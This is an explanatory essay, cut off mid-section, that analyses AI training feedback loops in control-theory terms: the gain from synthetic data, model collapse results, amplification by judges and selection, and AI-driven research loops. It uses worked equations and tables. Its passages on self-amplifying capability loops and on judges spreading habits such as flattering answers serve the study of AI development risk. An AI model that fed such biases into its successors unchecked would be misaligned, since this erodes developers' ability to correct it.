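# Loop gain and damping in AI training that feeds on its own output

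## Feedback, gain and damping: what the terms mean for AI training

In a feedback loop, the output of a process later returns to it as input. A thermostat works this way, and so does the insulin that keeps blood sugar steady. Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies when such loops settle and when they grow out of control. AI development now has several of these loops, because AI models write part of the text that later models learn from, grade many of the answers that later models give during training, and produce much of the software that companies use to build their successors. A mistake or an improvement in one model can therefore return in the next, either smaller or larger than it was.

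Åström and Murray's control textbook describes instability as the chief drawback of feedback. Its example is a microphone with the amplification turned up too high. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and if the volume is high enough, each pass comes back stronger than the last. Loop gain is the factor by which one turn of a loop multiplies a small disturbance. A gain of one, called unity gain, is the border between disturbances that fade and disturbances that grow. In AI training, one turn is a generation, from a model to the next model that developers train with its help. The disturbance is a deviation, which can be a bias, a bad habit or an unexpected improvement in ability. Damping is anything that lowers the gain or slows the growth of a disturbance.

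### Where a model's output comes back

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of exemplary answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people or from a mechanical check, such as the known answer to a sum or a test that a program has to pass. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe for using human judgements, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then train the language model to score highly on it.

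Model output enters this pipeline first as data. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from the AI company Anthropic, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material, alongside web pages and other datasets. Model output also enters unplanned, because the company's crawler gathers public web pages. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026, and by then earlier models had written some of what is on the web.

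A model's output can also return to training as grades. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small models of 1.7 billion parameters to judge candidate answers to questions against a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer should meet) by predicting the yes-or-no verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each criterion. The researchers intended these judges to serve as reward models, but they also measured the judges' accuracy by agreement with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o favours long answers, for example, a judge that copies the preference counts as accurate, and a model trained against that judge will probably pick it up. *ARES* (2026) combines both routes. A model writes a question, its answer and the rubric in a single pass from a raw pretraining document, so the document is the loop's main link to the outside world.

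The newest route for feedback is research work done by AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but said that no system could yet design its own successor unaided and that reaching that point was not inevitable. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same account, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share in February 2025 in the low single digits. Merged code, though, is a loose proxy for the research progress that would have to feed back through the loop.

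The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* uses the engineering distinction between open-loop systems, whose inputs do not depend on their outputs, and closed-loop systems, whose outputs return as inputs. It points out that two open-loop systems easily combine into a closed one. If a company trains on web text and its users post its model's answers on the web, the company has closed a loop without deciding to.

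### Error loops and capability loops

An error loop circulates a mistake, a bias or an unwanted trait. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives the example of a system that checks its training text against outside sources, picks up a false fact from a contaminated source, and from then on discards text that would have corrected it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a tighter loop, in which the same parameters generate and grade the answers. The grading then shares the biases of the answers, and rewards that depend on the model's confidence are too high for confident mistakes.

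In a capability loop, the ability to improve AI circulates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces its core to two steps. First, human labour and existing AI capability produce more efficient algorithms. Then those algorithms and computing power for training produce greater AI capability.

Both kinds of loop can run through the same channel. One batch of synthetic data may carry both a skill and a bias into the next model, so a developer who uses more of that data to get more of the skill also gets more of the bias, unless some check separates the two. Human data, outside checks and review damp errors, but hardly anyone tries to filter out improvements. A capability loop slows mainly because research gets harder once the easy discoveries are gone, or because computing power and time for experiments run short.

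### The basic equation

One line is enough for a first description of any of these loops:

next deviation = g × present deviation + u

Here g is the loop gain and u is the error that each generation adds regardless of what came before, for instance from a flawed data source. If u is constant and the starting model has no error, the deviation after n generations is u(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹), which equals u(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g) when g ≠ 1. When g is between zero and one, gⁿ approaches zero and the deviation levels off at u/(1 − g). When g is one or more, the sum grows without limit.

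| Loop gain g | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94u | 2.00u | 2.00u | 2.00u | 2u |
| 0.9 | 4.10u | 6.51u | 9.95u | 10.0u | 10u |
| 0.99 | 4.90u | 9.56u | 39.5u | 63.4u | 100u |
| 1.05 | 5.53u | 12.6u | 209u | 2,610u | none |

So a loop can do plenty of damage with a gain below 1. At a gain of 0.99, any single deviation shrinks by 1% a generation, but if each generation adds a new error of u, the total error grows toward a limit of 100u. This limit is also more sensitive to changes in gain when the gain is close to 1. Lowering the gain from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the limit to 50u, whereas lowering the gain from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces the limit only from 2u to 1.96u.

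The early columns show that the gain is hard to estimate from a short record. After ten generations, the loop with a gain of 0.99 has reached 9.6u and the loop with a gain of 1.05 has reached 12.6u. Measurement noise could easily hide that difference, even though the first loop will eventually level off and the second will keep growing. Engineers therefore keep the gain well below the point of instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable, and MIT's course textbook gives 2 to 5 as reasonable values. In this simple loop the margin is 1/g, so a gain of 0.5 gives a margin of 2, the bottom of that range, while a gain of 0.9 leaves room for a rise of only 11%.

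The arithmetic is the same for a capability loop, except that u is now the improvement from human researchers, new chips and other outside inputs. With g at 0.5, each unit of outside improvement ends up as two, so progress can be fast even with a gain below one. Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that heavy spending on AI research can produce rapid gains in a loop that damps every deviation, and that a loop with a gain above one may at first amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

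Deviations can also spread between companies. Suppose two developers each have an internal gain of 0.6, and their models also learn from each other's output with a factor of 0.5. Each developer would be stable alone because its gain is below one. But a deviation that both share comes back at 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 times its size, so the pair is unstable. Burtsev derives the general condition for improvements that spread between laboratories, and the same algebra applies to unwelcome deviations.

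### Over-correction and delay

When the gain g is positive, a bias keeps its direction from one model to the next. Corrections can make g negative. Suppose that 90% of a bias carries over to the next model, and that developers measure the bias and add counter-examples that push against it with a strength of c times the measured amount. Then g = 0.9 − c. At c = 0.9, the bias is gone in one generation. At c = 1.5, the gain is −0.6, so the bias flips sign and shrinks each time, going from 1 to −0.6 to 0.36. At c = 2.1, the gain is −1.2, and the bias goes from 1 to −1.2 to 1.44 to −1.73, because each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

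The stable range therefore runs from −1 to +1. A gain between −1 and zero is useful because it reduces steady errors. At −0.6, for example, they level off at u/1.6, which is less than u. Amplifier designers rely on this reduction, and a textbook chapter on MIT OpenCourseWare uses it as the test for whether feedback is negative.

Delay lowers the correction strength at which the loop becomes unstable. If the measurement takes a generation to arrive, developers correct each new model for the bias of the model before last, and the next deviation is 0.9 times the present one minus c times the previous one, where c is the correction strength. With prompt measurement, any correction strength up to 1.9 is stable; with the delay, c has to stay below 1. A prompt correction with c = 1.1 cuts the bias to a fifth of its size in one generation, with the sign reversed. The same correction applied late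 is suited to a model that developers have already replaced, so the bias swings slowly back and forth, with successive peaks of 1, −1.25, 1.47 and −1.63, and the swings keep growing.

Another MIT OpenCourseWare chapter analyzes the electrical counterpart, an amplifier with three equal lags. At one frequency, the lags together reverse the signal exactly, so feedback meant to oppose the signal reinforces it. The loop gain at that frequency reaches 1 when the amplification is 8.

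The same limit applies inside a single training run. *EntroPIC* (2025) is a method for holding a language model's entropy steady. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible outputs. At each step, the method corrects in proportion to the present error and to the accumulated past errors. In its stability analysis, the share of an error that carries over to the next step is 1 − CK, where K is the strength of the proportional correction and C is a constant of the system. If the method uses only the present error, this share must lie between −1 and 1 for stability, so CK must be below 2. Any use of past errors lowers this limit.

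### When amplification passes damping

Where changes follow one another quickly, it is handier to treat them as continuous and write

growth rate = amplification − damping

A deviation with growth rate r changes by a factor of e^(rt) in time t. A positive rate corresponds to a loop gain above one and a negative rate to a gain between zero and one.

With damping fixed at 1.0, a small rise in amplification can reverse the long-run outcome. At an amplification of 0.9, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in ten units of time and to under 1% in fifty. At 1.1, it grows to 2.7 times its size in ten units and to about 150 times in fifty. If the amplification rises gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, the growth rate moves smoothly from −0.1 to +0.1, and there is very little visible change for some time after it crosses zero. The growth rate also passes smoothly through zero in Burtsev's model, which is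 why he expects a newly self-amplifying research process to be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration.

Delay has a milder effect in a reinforcing loop like this one than in a correcting loop. In Burtsev's equations, delay doesn't change the threshold above which deviations grow, but it limits how fast they grow. If an improvement returns multiplied by 1.5 in a successor model six months later, deviations can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much research the company does in those months.

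### Anchors, friction and saturation

An anchor works like a spring. It ties the model to a fixed reference, such as human-written text or an unchanged earlier model, and pulls harder the further the model moves away. A speed limit, such as a cap on how far one round of training may shift the model, works more like friction. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step. An anchor that pulls it back by 15% of its size per step makes it shrink by 5% per step instead. A speed limit that halves every movement leaves it growing by 5% per step, so it doubles in about 14 steps instead of 7 and keeps growing. The slower growth gives people more time to notice the deviation. An anchor works like a spring only while its reference stays fixed. If developers reset the reference to the latest model in every generation, the reference drifts along with the model, and the anchor only slows the drift, as friction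 does.

When the gain is above one, a deviation usually stops growing eventually, because the gain tends to fall as the deviation gets larger. This is called saturation, and according to MIT's course textbook it usually accompanies positive feedback. The howl from a microphone, for example, gets only as loud as the amplifier can make it. Suppose the gain is 1.5/(1 + x), where x is the size of the deviation. A tiny deviation grows by almost half in each generation, but growth slows to a stop as x approaches 0.5, where the gain is one. A deviation that started at 0.01 would still have grown fiftyfold, and whether that is tolerable depends on what x measures. In a capability loop, Burtsev expects saturation to come from research getting harder near the limits of a given approach. That would bring the gain back below one until a new scientific advance moved those limits outwards.

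London's Millennium Bridge is the best-known engineering case of crossing this kind of threshold. On its opening day, 10 June 2000, the footbridge swayed sideways whenever the crowd was large, and it closed two days later. Its engineers' account, Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, describes the walkers as "negative dampers", each of whom fed a little energy into the sway, and blames people falling into step with the deck. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that walking in step was a consequence of the sway. On their account, each walker reduces the bridge's damping a little on average, in step or not, and the sway grows once the crowd has cancelled the damping. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes a test on the north span, which had room for perhaps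 700 people. The movement rose only slightly until 166 people were walking, then jumped so violently that the test had to stop. On opening day the sway saturated only when people could no longer walk normally. The engineers decided against stiffening the bridge and installed 37 viscous dampers and more than 50 tuned-mass absorbers. They aimed to raise the sideways damping from about 1% to between 15% and 20% of the critical level, at which a structure returns to rest without swinging. Adding friction was enough because the cables already supplied the spring. When 2,000 people walked across in January 2002, the accelerations were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits. Ingenia's account warns that a bridge's good behaviour under smaller crowds is no guide to what it will do at the critical number.

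On the bridge, the crowd grew while the damping stayed the same. Something similar could happen in AI development as capability grows, with better models writing more of the data and doing more of the grading and research, while human text and human attention grow slowly if at all. But better models may also make better checkers, which would raise the damping along with the amplification. In each loop, the gain could therefore rise or fall with capability.

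## Training on a model's own output, and how much human data keeps it stable

The loop through training data is the easiest one to work out on paper. Take the smallest possible model, a single number that estimates the average height of a population. In each generation the developer measures some people, adds λ synthetic heights for every real one, and takes the average of everything as the new estimate. The synthetic heights come from the present model, so they scatter around its estimate. Suppose that estimate is too high by d. The real heights make up 1/(1 + λ) of the data and are free of this error, while the synthetic heights make up λ/(1 + λ) and carry all of it. On average, then,

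next deviation = λ/(1 + λ) × d

The loop gain is the synthetic share of the data. One synthetic height per real one gives a gain of 0.5, and nine give 0.9. The gain reaches one only when there is no human data, which here means anything that no model produced, including photographs and measurements. A high synthetic share still amplifies errors. At nine to one, a constant error of u per generation builds up to 10u.

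### What happens without human data

With no human data, the gain is exactly one, and nothing pulls the estimate back toward the true value. Each generation inherits the sampling error of earlier generations and adds its own. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, note that the variance of such an estimate, its average squared error, grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times what it was after the first.

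Retraining on a model's own output harms the spread of the data more than the average. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) analyze a model that is just a bell curve. They fit the curve to n points, draw n new points from it, refit it to those points, and repeat. They prove that the expected spread shrinks by at least a constant factor each generation, so the model ends up producing the same point over and over.

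The spread shrinks even though each fit gets the variance right on average, because the errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the spread by 20% and another underestimates it by 20%, 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original remains. Larger samples have smaller errors and bring this factor closer to one, which slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. For a one-dimensional bell curve, the average spread halves in about 25 generations with 10 points per generation, about 275 with 100 points, and about 2,770 with 1,000.

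Researchers call this kind of decay across generations model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, distinguish an early stage from a late one. Early on, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later, its whole output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data. Rare cases go first because a finite sample can miss them. An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. A model that merely counts frequencies would then give it a probability of zero, and later models trained only on that model's output could not recover it. Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove for a simple statistical model of language that purely synthetic training always ends in collapse.

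### A stability condition for larger models

Retraining an image or language model involves a good deal more than taking an average. Bertrand and colleagues derived a condition for models of this kind. A developer trains a first model on real data, then repeatedly fine-tunes it on the same real data plus λ synthetic examples for each real one. The loop settles if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model that the chosen architecture can represent. This distance is roughly the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the parameters move away from their best setting, so it corresponds to the spring's stiffness. L limits how fast the curvature of the model's log-probability, as a function of its parameters, can change from one example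 to a similar one. The curvature on synthetic data can therefore differ from the curvature on real data by at most Lε, and Lε/α is that maximum difference as a fraction of the stiffness.

If s is the left-hand side, the theorem says the gain is at most s/(1 − s). For example, when λ is 0.25, a fifth of the data is synthetic. With a perfect match (ε = 0), s is 0.25 and the gain is at most 0.33. If Lε/α is 0.5, s rises to 0.375 and the bound to 0.6. If Lε/α is 1, s is 0.5 and the bound is 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gain below 1.

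So a better first model lowers the bound for the same amount of synthetic data. A model that matches human data closely produces less error for the next generation to copy. At least in this loop, greater capability therefore adds damping, as long as "better" means "closer to the data". The usual worry about feedback in AI is the opposite, that the gain will rise as models improve.

The bound is also loose. At ε = 0 and λ = 0.5 it equals 1, while the gain in the height example is only 0.33. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter bound. Its stability condition is λ < α/(2Lε), provided that Lε < α, and at ε = 0 its bound reduces to λ/(1 + λ), which is the gain in the height example. The table converts both stability conditions into the largest share of synthetic data for which each guarantees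 stability.

| Mismatch Lε/α | Bertrand and colleagues | Ferbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 98% |

The quality of the model matters far more under the later theorem. With a mismatch of 0.01, it allows almost any mixture of human and synthetic data, whereas the older condition never allowed more than a third of the data to be synthetic. Both results assume unlimited samples and hold only for a loop that starts close enough to the best setting. The three constants are also hard to measure in a large network, so the theorems are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to a safe share of synthetic data.

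Bertrand and colleagues tested the idea on two image sets, CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small pictures of objects and animals, and FFHQ-64, with 70,000 faces. After each round of fine-tuning, they generated as many images as the real set contained, added a fraction λ of them to the real images, and continued training. Every model that trained only on its own images got steadily worse. With the real images kept in, EDM, a diffusion model that builds a picture by removing noise step by step, remained stable on CIFAR-10 for every λ up to 1, the highest mixed ratio they tried. On FFHQ-64 the same type of model was stable only below about 0.5. The CIFAR-10 result is well outside the range covered by the original guarantee. This is possible because the condition guarantees that the loop settles below the limit, but the loop may also settle above it. The only certain upper limit is that λ must be finite,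 since the bell curve collapses without real data however well the first one fitted.

Similar mathematics applies when a model changes people's behaviour. A lender's model affects who applies for a loan and on what terms, so the next model learns from a population that the previous one has altered. Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020. They multiply how far the data move when the model changes by how strongly the training objective reacts to that move, then divide by the objective's curvature. Repeated retraining settles if the result is below one. For heights, the data move by the synthetic share and the other two quantities cancel, so the gain is again λ/(1 + λ). Bertrand and colleagues point out that their own theorem needs weaker assumptions, since these only have to hold near the best setting, whereas work on performative prediction usually aims at convergence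 from any starting point.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much this threatens real AI development, and much of the dispute is about what happens to old data. Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation on a fixed number of samples from the model before it. Alemohammad and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed real dataset and adding new real data, but in almost all of their tests the synthetic data came only from the latest model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that existing internet data remains available when new models are trained. Online text accumulates, and training sets grow too. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) and its third on 15 trillion.

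They compared the two regimes on small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, starting with TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of children's stories. In each generation, they sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model, either discarded or kept the old data, and trained a new model from scratch. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when they discarded the old data, but stayed level or fell when they kept all of it. A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules showed the same difference over eight generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data in this experiment means only data from outside the loop.

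For linear regression they could calculate the difference exactly. If the developer replaces the data each time, the squared error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The synthetic batch of generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds just 1/i² to the squared error.

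When all later data come from models, accumulation leaves the loop gain at exactly one, which is less reassuring than the bound. Suppose a height estimate is off by d. The new batch scatters around the current estimate, which is already the average of the old data, so averaging the two returns the same estimate, still off by d. Accumulation makes each new random error smaller but doesn't remove old ones.

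Accumulating data slows the drift caused by errors that always point the same way, but doesn't stop it. If every synthetic batch is off by a further u in one direction, the estimate moves by u/2, then u/3, then u/4, and the total grows without limit. After 100 generations the drift is only about 4.2u, compared with 99u when each generation's data replaces the last. This might be part of why the image models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues did less well. These were variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't end it, and details such as glasses faded from the generated faces.

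*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) constructs families of distributions in which the first model, fitted to n real points, is very accurate. After n synthetic points are added and the model is fitted again, the probability that the second model is badly wrong doesn't shrink as n grows. This happens because the families include curves with extremely narrow peaks, and the second fit can score highly by placing such a peak over a cluster of synthetic points. The families are artificial and may depend on n, so the result doesn't predict what will happen to language models, but it rules out any general theorem that keeping the old data is enough to keep training stable.

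### Harm from small amounts of synthetic data

The most pessimistic result in this literature comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who argue that a synthetic share of as little as 1% can be harmful. In their simplest case, a regression with d parameters and n examples, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the truth. More data shrink the first term but leave the second alone. Past some point, then, a larger dataset of the same composition no longer helps.

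At a share of 1%, that second term is a ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1, it overtakes the ordinary error only once there are 10,000 examples per parameter. The crossover comes at 100 examples per parameter for a share of 10%, and at four for a share of 50%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" for errors that grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for something much milder, errors that stop improving, so both results can be right.

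The plateau doesn't depend on feedback either. One contaminated batch from an outside source is enough to produce it, so it comes from u rather than g. Dohmatob and colleagues also close the loop, with the same share of real data in every generation. The effect of the original synthetic error is then multiplied by p, the synthetic share, each generation, and the final squared error is 1/(1 − p²) times the ordinary one. That factor is 1.3 at a synthetic share of one half, 5.3 at 90% and 50 at 99%. The error grows with every generation only as p approaches one.

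Their work also qualifies the conclusion that better models lower the gain. This applies to more accurate models, because a generator closer to the truth has a smaller c², but it doesn't automatically extend to models that are merely bigger. A larger learner can copy the errors in poor synthetic data more faithfully. In tests with small language models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper networks did better up to a point, but shallower ones overtook them beyond roughly 30 billion tokens. In their theory, the ordering of larger and smaller models depends on the ratio of parameters to data and can reverse.

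### Reused and new human data

A developer can satisfy the condition of Bertrand and colleagues by keeping one human dataset permanently, which is enough for stability alone. Bertrand and colleagues emphasize this in response to Alemohammad and colleagues, whose experiments had suggested that stability requires a supply of new real data.

Reusing the same human data adds no new information. Suppose that every generation in the height example uses equal numbers of real and synthetic heights. If the real heights are the same each time, the loop settles around the average of that sample, including the sample's error, and the long-run squared error is 4/3 of what the human data alone would give. Simulations by Dohmatob and colleagues also showed a loss, with five rounds of half-and-half mixing giving a larger error than training on the real half alone. If the developer instead measures new people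 each time, the long-run squared error is 2/3 of what one generation's human data alone would give, because the synthetic heights carry some information from earlier measurements.

Combining new human data with accumulation increases the contrast. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) derives the squared error of an average over all data so far when a fixed share of every new batch is synthetic. The table uses this formula and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formulas for loops without new human data, with the first generation's error set to 1.

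| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Everything so far, human data only at the start | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Everything so far, new batches 10% human | 1 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Everything so far, new batches 50% human | 1 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| Human data only, all of it kept | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

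With even a small share of new human data, an error that would otherwise be permanent eventually shrinks. But when only 10% of the data is human, halving the initial error takes roughly a thousand generations, compared with two when all of it is human. Amin and colleagues find that when less than half the data is synthetic, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of generations, as it does with all-human data. Above one half, the error falls more slowly as the synthetic share rises.

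Neither kind of human data removes an error that the training method itself adds in every generation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies a loop in which a fixed share of each generation's data is new and real. Developers have to stop a diffusion model's noise removal slightly early, for numerical reasons, which leaves a trace of blur. This blur accumulates even if everything else in training is perfect. The models converge quickly, but to a limit that differs from the real data, with the greatest loss in fine detail. The formula for this limit is the basic equation applied separately to each feature of the data. With 10% real data, a coarse feature that loses 1% of its strength in one pass ends up 9% weaker, and a finer feature that loses 10% ends up 53% weaker. The paper's remedy is to reduce the blur from one generation to the next,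 which in theory removes the build-up completely.

More data can't always undo a systematic distortion either. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies how statisticians choose which variables to use, such as which of 4,088 genes to keep for a prediction. When models supply the labels, the ranking of the variables can drift and even reverse. Accumulating data then makes the estimated ranking more precise but doesn't correct it. Keeping a fixed fraction of real labels preserves part of the correct ranking but leaves the precision unchanged.

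### When sampling pushes the gain above one

All the gains so far stayed at or below one on the assumption that the synthetic data follow the model's own probabilities. Developers can change those probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even more likely. Developers have good reason to lower the temperature when producing training data, because doing so tends to make individual answers more reliable.

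Suppose people use two phrasings equally often, but a model has a slight preference d for one of them. Sampling at temperature T turns this into a preference of about d/T in the synthetic data. If synthetic data make up a share p of the next model's training data, that model's preference is about p/T times d, so the gain per generation is p/T. At a temperature of 0.7, the gain exceeds 1 once more than 70% of the data is synthetic, even if nearly 30% is still human. At 90% synthetic data the gain is 1.29, and a model that starts at 51 to 49 drifts further each generation until saturation stops it at about 93 to 7.

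Here the loop gain crosses one in an ordinary setup, with human data present throughout. The language-model experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues are consistent with this. When they replaced the data each round, error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they accumulated all the data instead, they saw no collapse at either temperature.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) treat the general case, with any number of possible outputs, as a control problem. Their equation gives the same threshold for two equally common phrasings. They also derive a ratio of new human to synthetic data that guarantees convergence, and conclude that loops need more human data than an earlier analysis implied. That analysis measured distance in a way that makes almost any two distributions look close when there are very many possible outputs. If the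 rarest output has a probability of one in a million in human data, the new guarantee requires more than two trillion human examples per synthetic one at a temperature of 1. No developer could meet that, and far less is enough in the simple cases above, so the result is best read as a proof that a safe ratio exists.

Amin and colleagues describe another way an error can sustain itself. If a classifier's first dataset lacks a certain rare case, the classifier may label that case wrongly. Its wrong labels then enter the data alongside correct human ones, and with ordinary training the classifier learns whichever label is in the majority. If more than half of the labels are synthetic, the wrong ones may remain the majority forever. With three quarters synthetic, the chance of that is at least one half. Majority voting acts here like a very low temperature because it turns a narrow lead into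 a certain answer.

They also show that this trap isn't inherent in the data. A developer who still has the previous model can compare its answers with the new labels, and any label that differs must have come from outside the loop. An algorithm that learns from these disagreements keeps improving at any synthetic share below 100%, although it needs more data as the share rises.

### How much of today's data is synthetic

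Marchi and colleagues write that developers now routinely train language models on synthetic data because the supply of good human text no longer keeps pace with the models. The proportion is harder to establish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data among the training data but doesn't give its share. Developers may not know how much of their web text is synthetic. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SynthSentry* that anyone using a large web crawl has to assume it is contaminated to an unknown degree.

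Unlabelled synthetic text raises the loop gain unintentionally. Suppose a developer deliberately makes 30% of a training set synthetic and treats the rest as human, but models wrote 40% of that rest. The true synthetic share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. Only text from before about 2022 is certain to be human, and the supply of it is fixed. That text can help stabilize the loop, but it contains no information about later events.

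Myakala and colleagues tried to measure contamination by scoring text against older human writing on vocabulary, rare phrases and how predictable it is to several small models. The scores ranked test collections correctly by degree of contamination. In a small follow-up check, however, contaminated data caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and filtering too hard risked discarding good text. Developers can also filter with a verifier that judges quality instead of origin, which changes the loop in other ways. Both kinds of filter may miss traits that pass between models through harmless-looking data.

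Training on output from other companies' models complicates the calculation further. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a population of models as a network, with an arrow wherever one model learns from another's output. They count a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. In their analysis, collapse depends on whether every model that feeds into it has a path back to a stable source, such as human data. In one of their examples, a model learns both from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output, and both models collapse. A developer with a reliable supply of human data can therefore still pick up drift from a less careful developer's model.

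## Choosing what to train on: outside checks and self-grading

The synthetic data discussed so far were unfiltered model output, but developers usually sample many answers and train only on those that pass a check or score well. Users can also do the selecting. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and Ferbach and colleagues point out that the JourneyDB dataset contains only the pictures that users picked to enlarge. Selection can raise the quality of the data in every generation, but it also amplifies anything else the chosen outputs have in common.

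### Selection as amplification

Suppose that 1% of human answers open with a compliment to the reader, and that a judge keeps 60% of the complimentary answers but only 40% of the rest. A complimentary answer is then 1.5 times as likely to get through, so while the habit is rare, selection makes it about 1.5 times as common. If A is this amplification and p is the synthetic share of the next model's training data,

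gain = A × p

With A at 1.5, the gain reaches one when two thirds of the data are synthetic. The amplification falls as the habit spreads, because more of the competing answers have it too, so the habit always settles at some level. The table shows that level for a judge whose preference never changes.

| Synthetic share | Gain while the habit is rare | Share of answers with the habit in the end |
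|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.90 | 3.5% |
| 67% | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 41% |
| 90% | 1.35 | 70% |
| 100% | 1.50 | 100% |

The habit grows gradually as the synthetic share passes the threshold. But between a synthetic share of 60% and one of 80%, it goes from a minor oddity to two answers in five, though the judge is equally biased in both cases. A stronger preference lowers the threshold. If complimentary answers were three times as likely as others to get through, the threshold would be a synthetic share of one third.

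Picking the best of K outputs can multiply the probability of any one output by at most K. Ferbach and colleagues use this limit to prove that a loop stays within a fixed distance of its human data if λ < 1/(K − 1), where λ is again the number of synthetic examples per real one. In other words, K times the synthetic share must be below one, so for Midjourney's four pictures the share would have to stay under 25%. This threshold assumes the worst case, since an output's probability rises by the full factor of K only if the output is rare and nearly always wins. In their test on CIFAR-10 pictures, a loop with one selected synthetic picture for every two real ones kept its ten classes roughly equal, although the guarantee covers that mixture only when K is 2.

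With no real data, selection eventually removes all variety that affects the score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score rises in each generation by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the scores, until only top-scoring outputs remain. The improvement depends on the same differences between outputs that selection removes. Selection can also amplify traits that aren't part of the score. In another CIFAR-10 run, the researchers selected pictures that a classifier could recognize with confidence, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes became increasingly unequal in size.

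The preferences of the people selecting the data may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze a loop in which users come to like what models show them. If all the data are selected synthetic outputs, whichever output starts with an advantage comes to dominate, so small chance differences at the start decide the outcome. With enough outside reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. A small amount may not be enough, particularly against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited share of real pictures failed to protect an image model from hostile selection.

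### Retraining through an outside verifier

The same amplification is useful when the check favours the truth. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which the current model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones. No new human data enter the loop after the first model.

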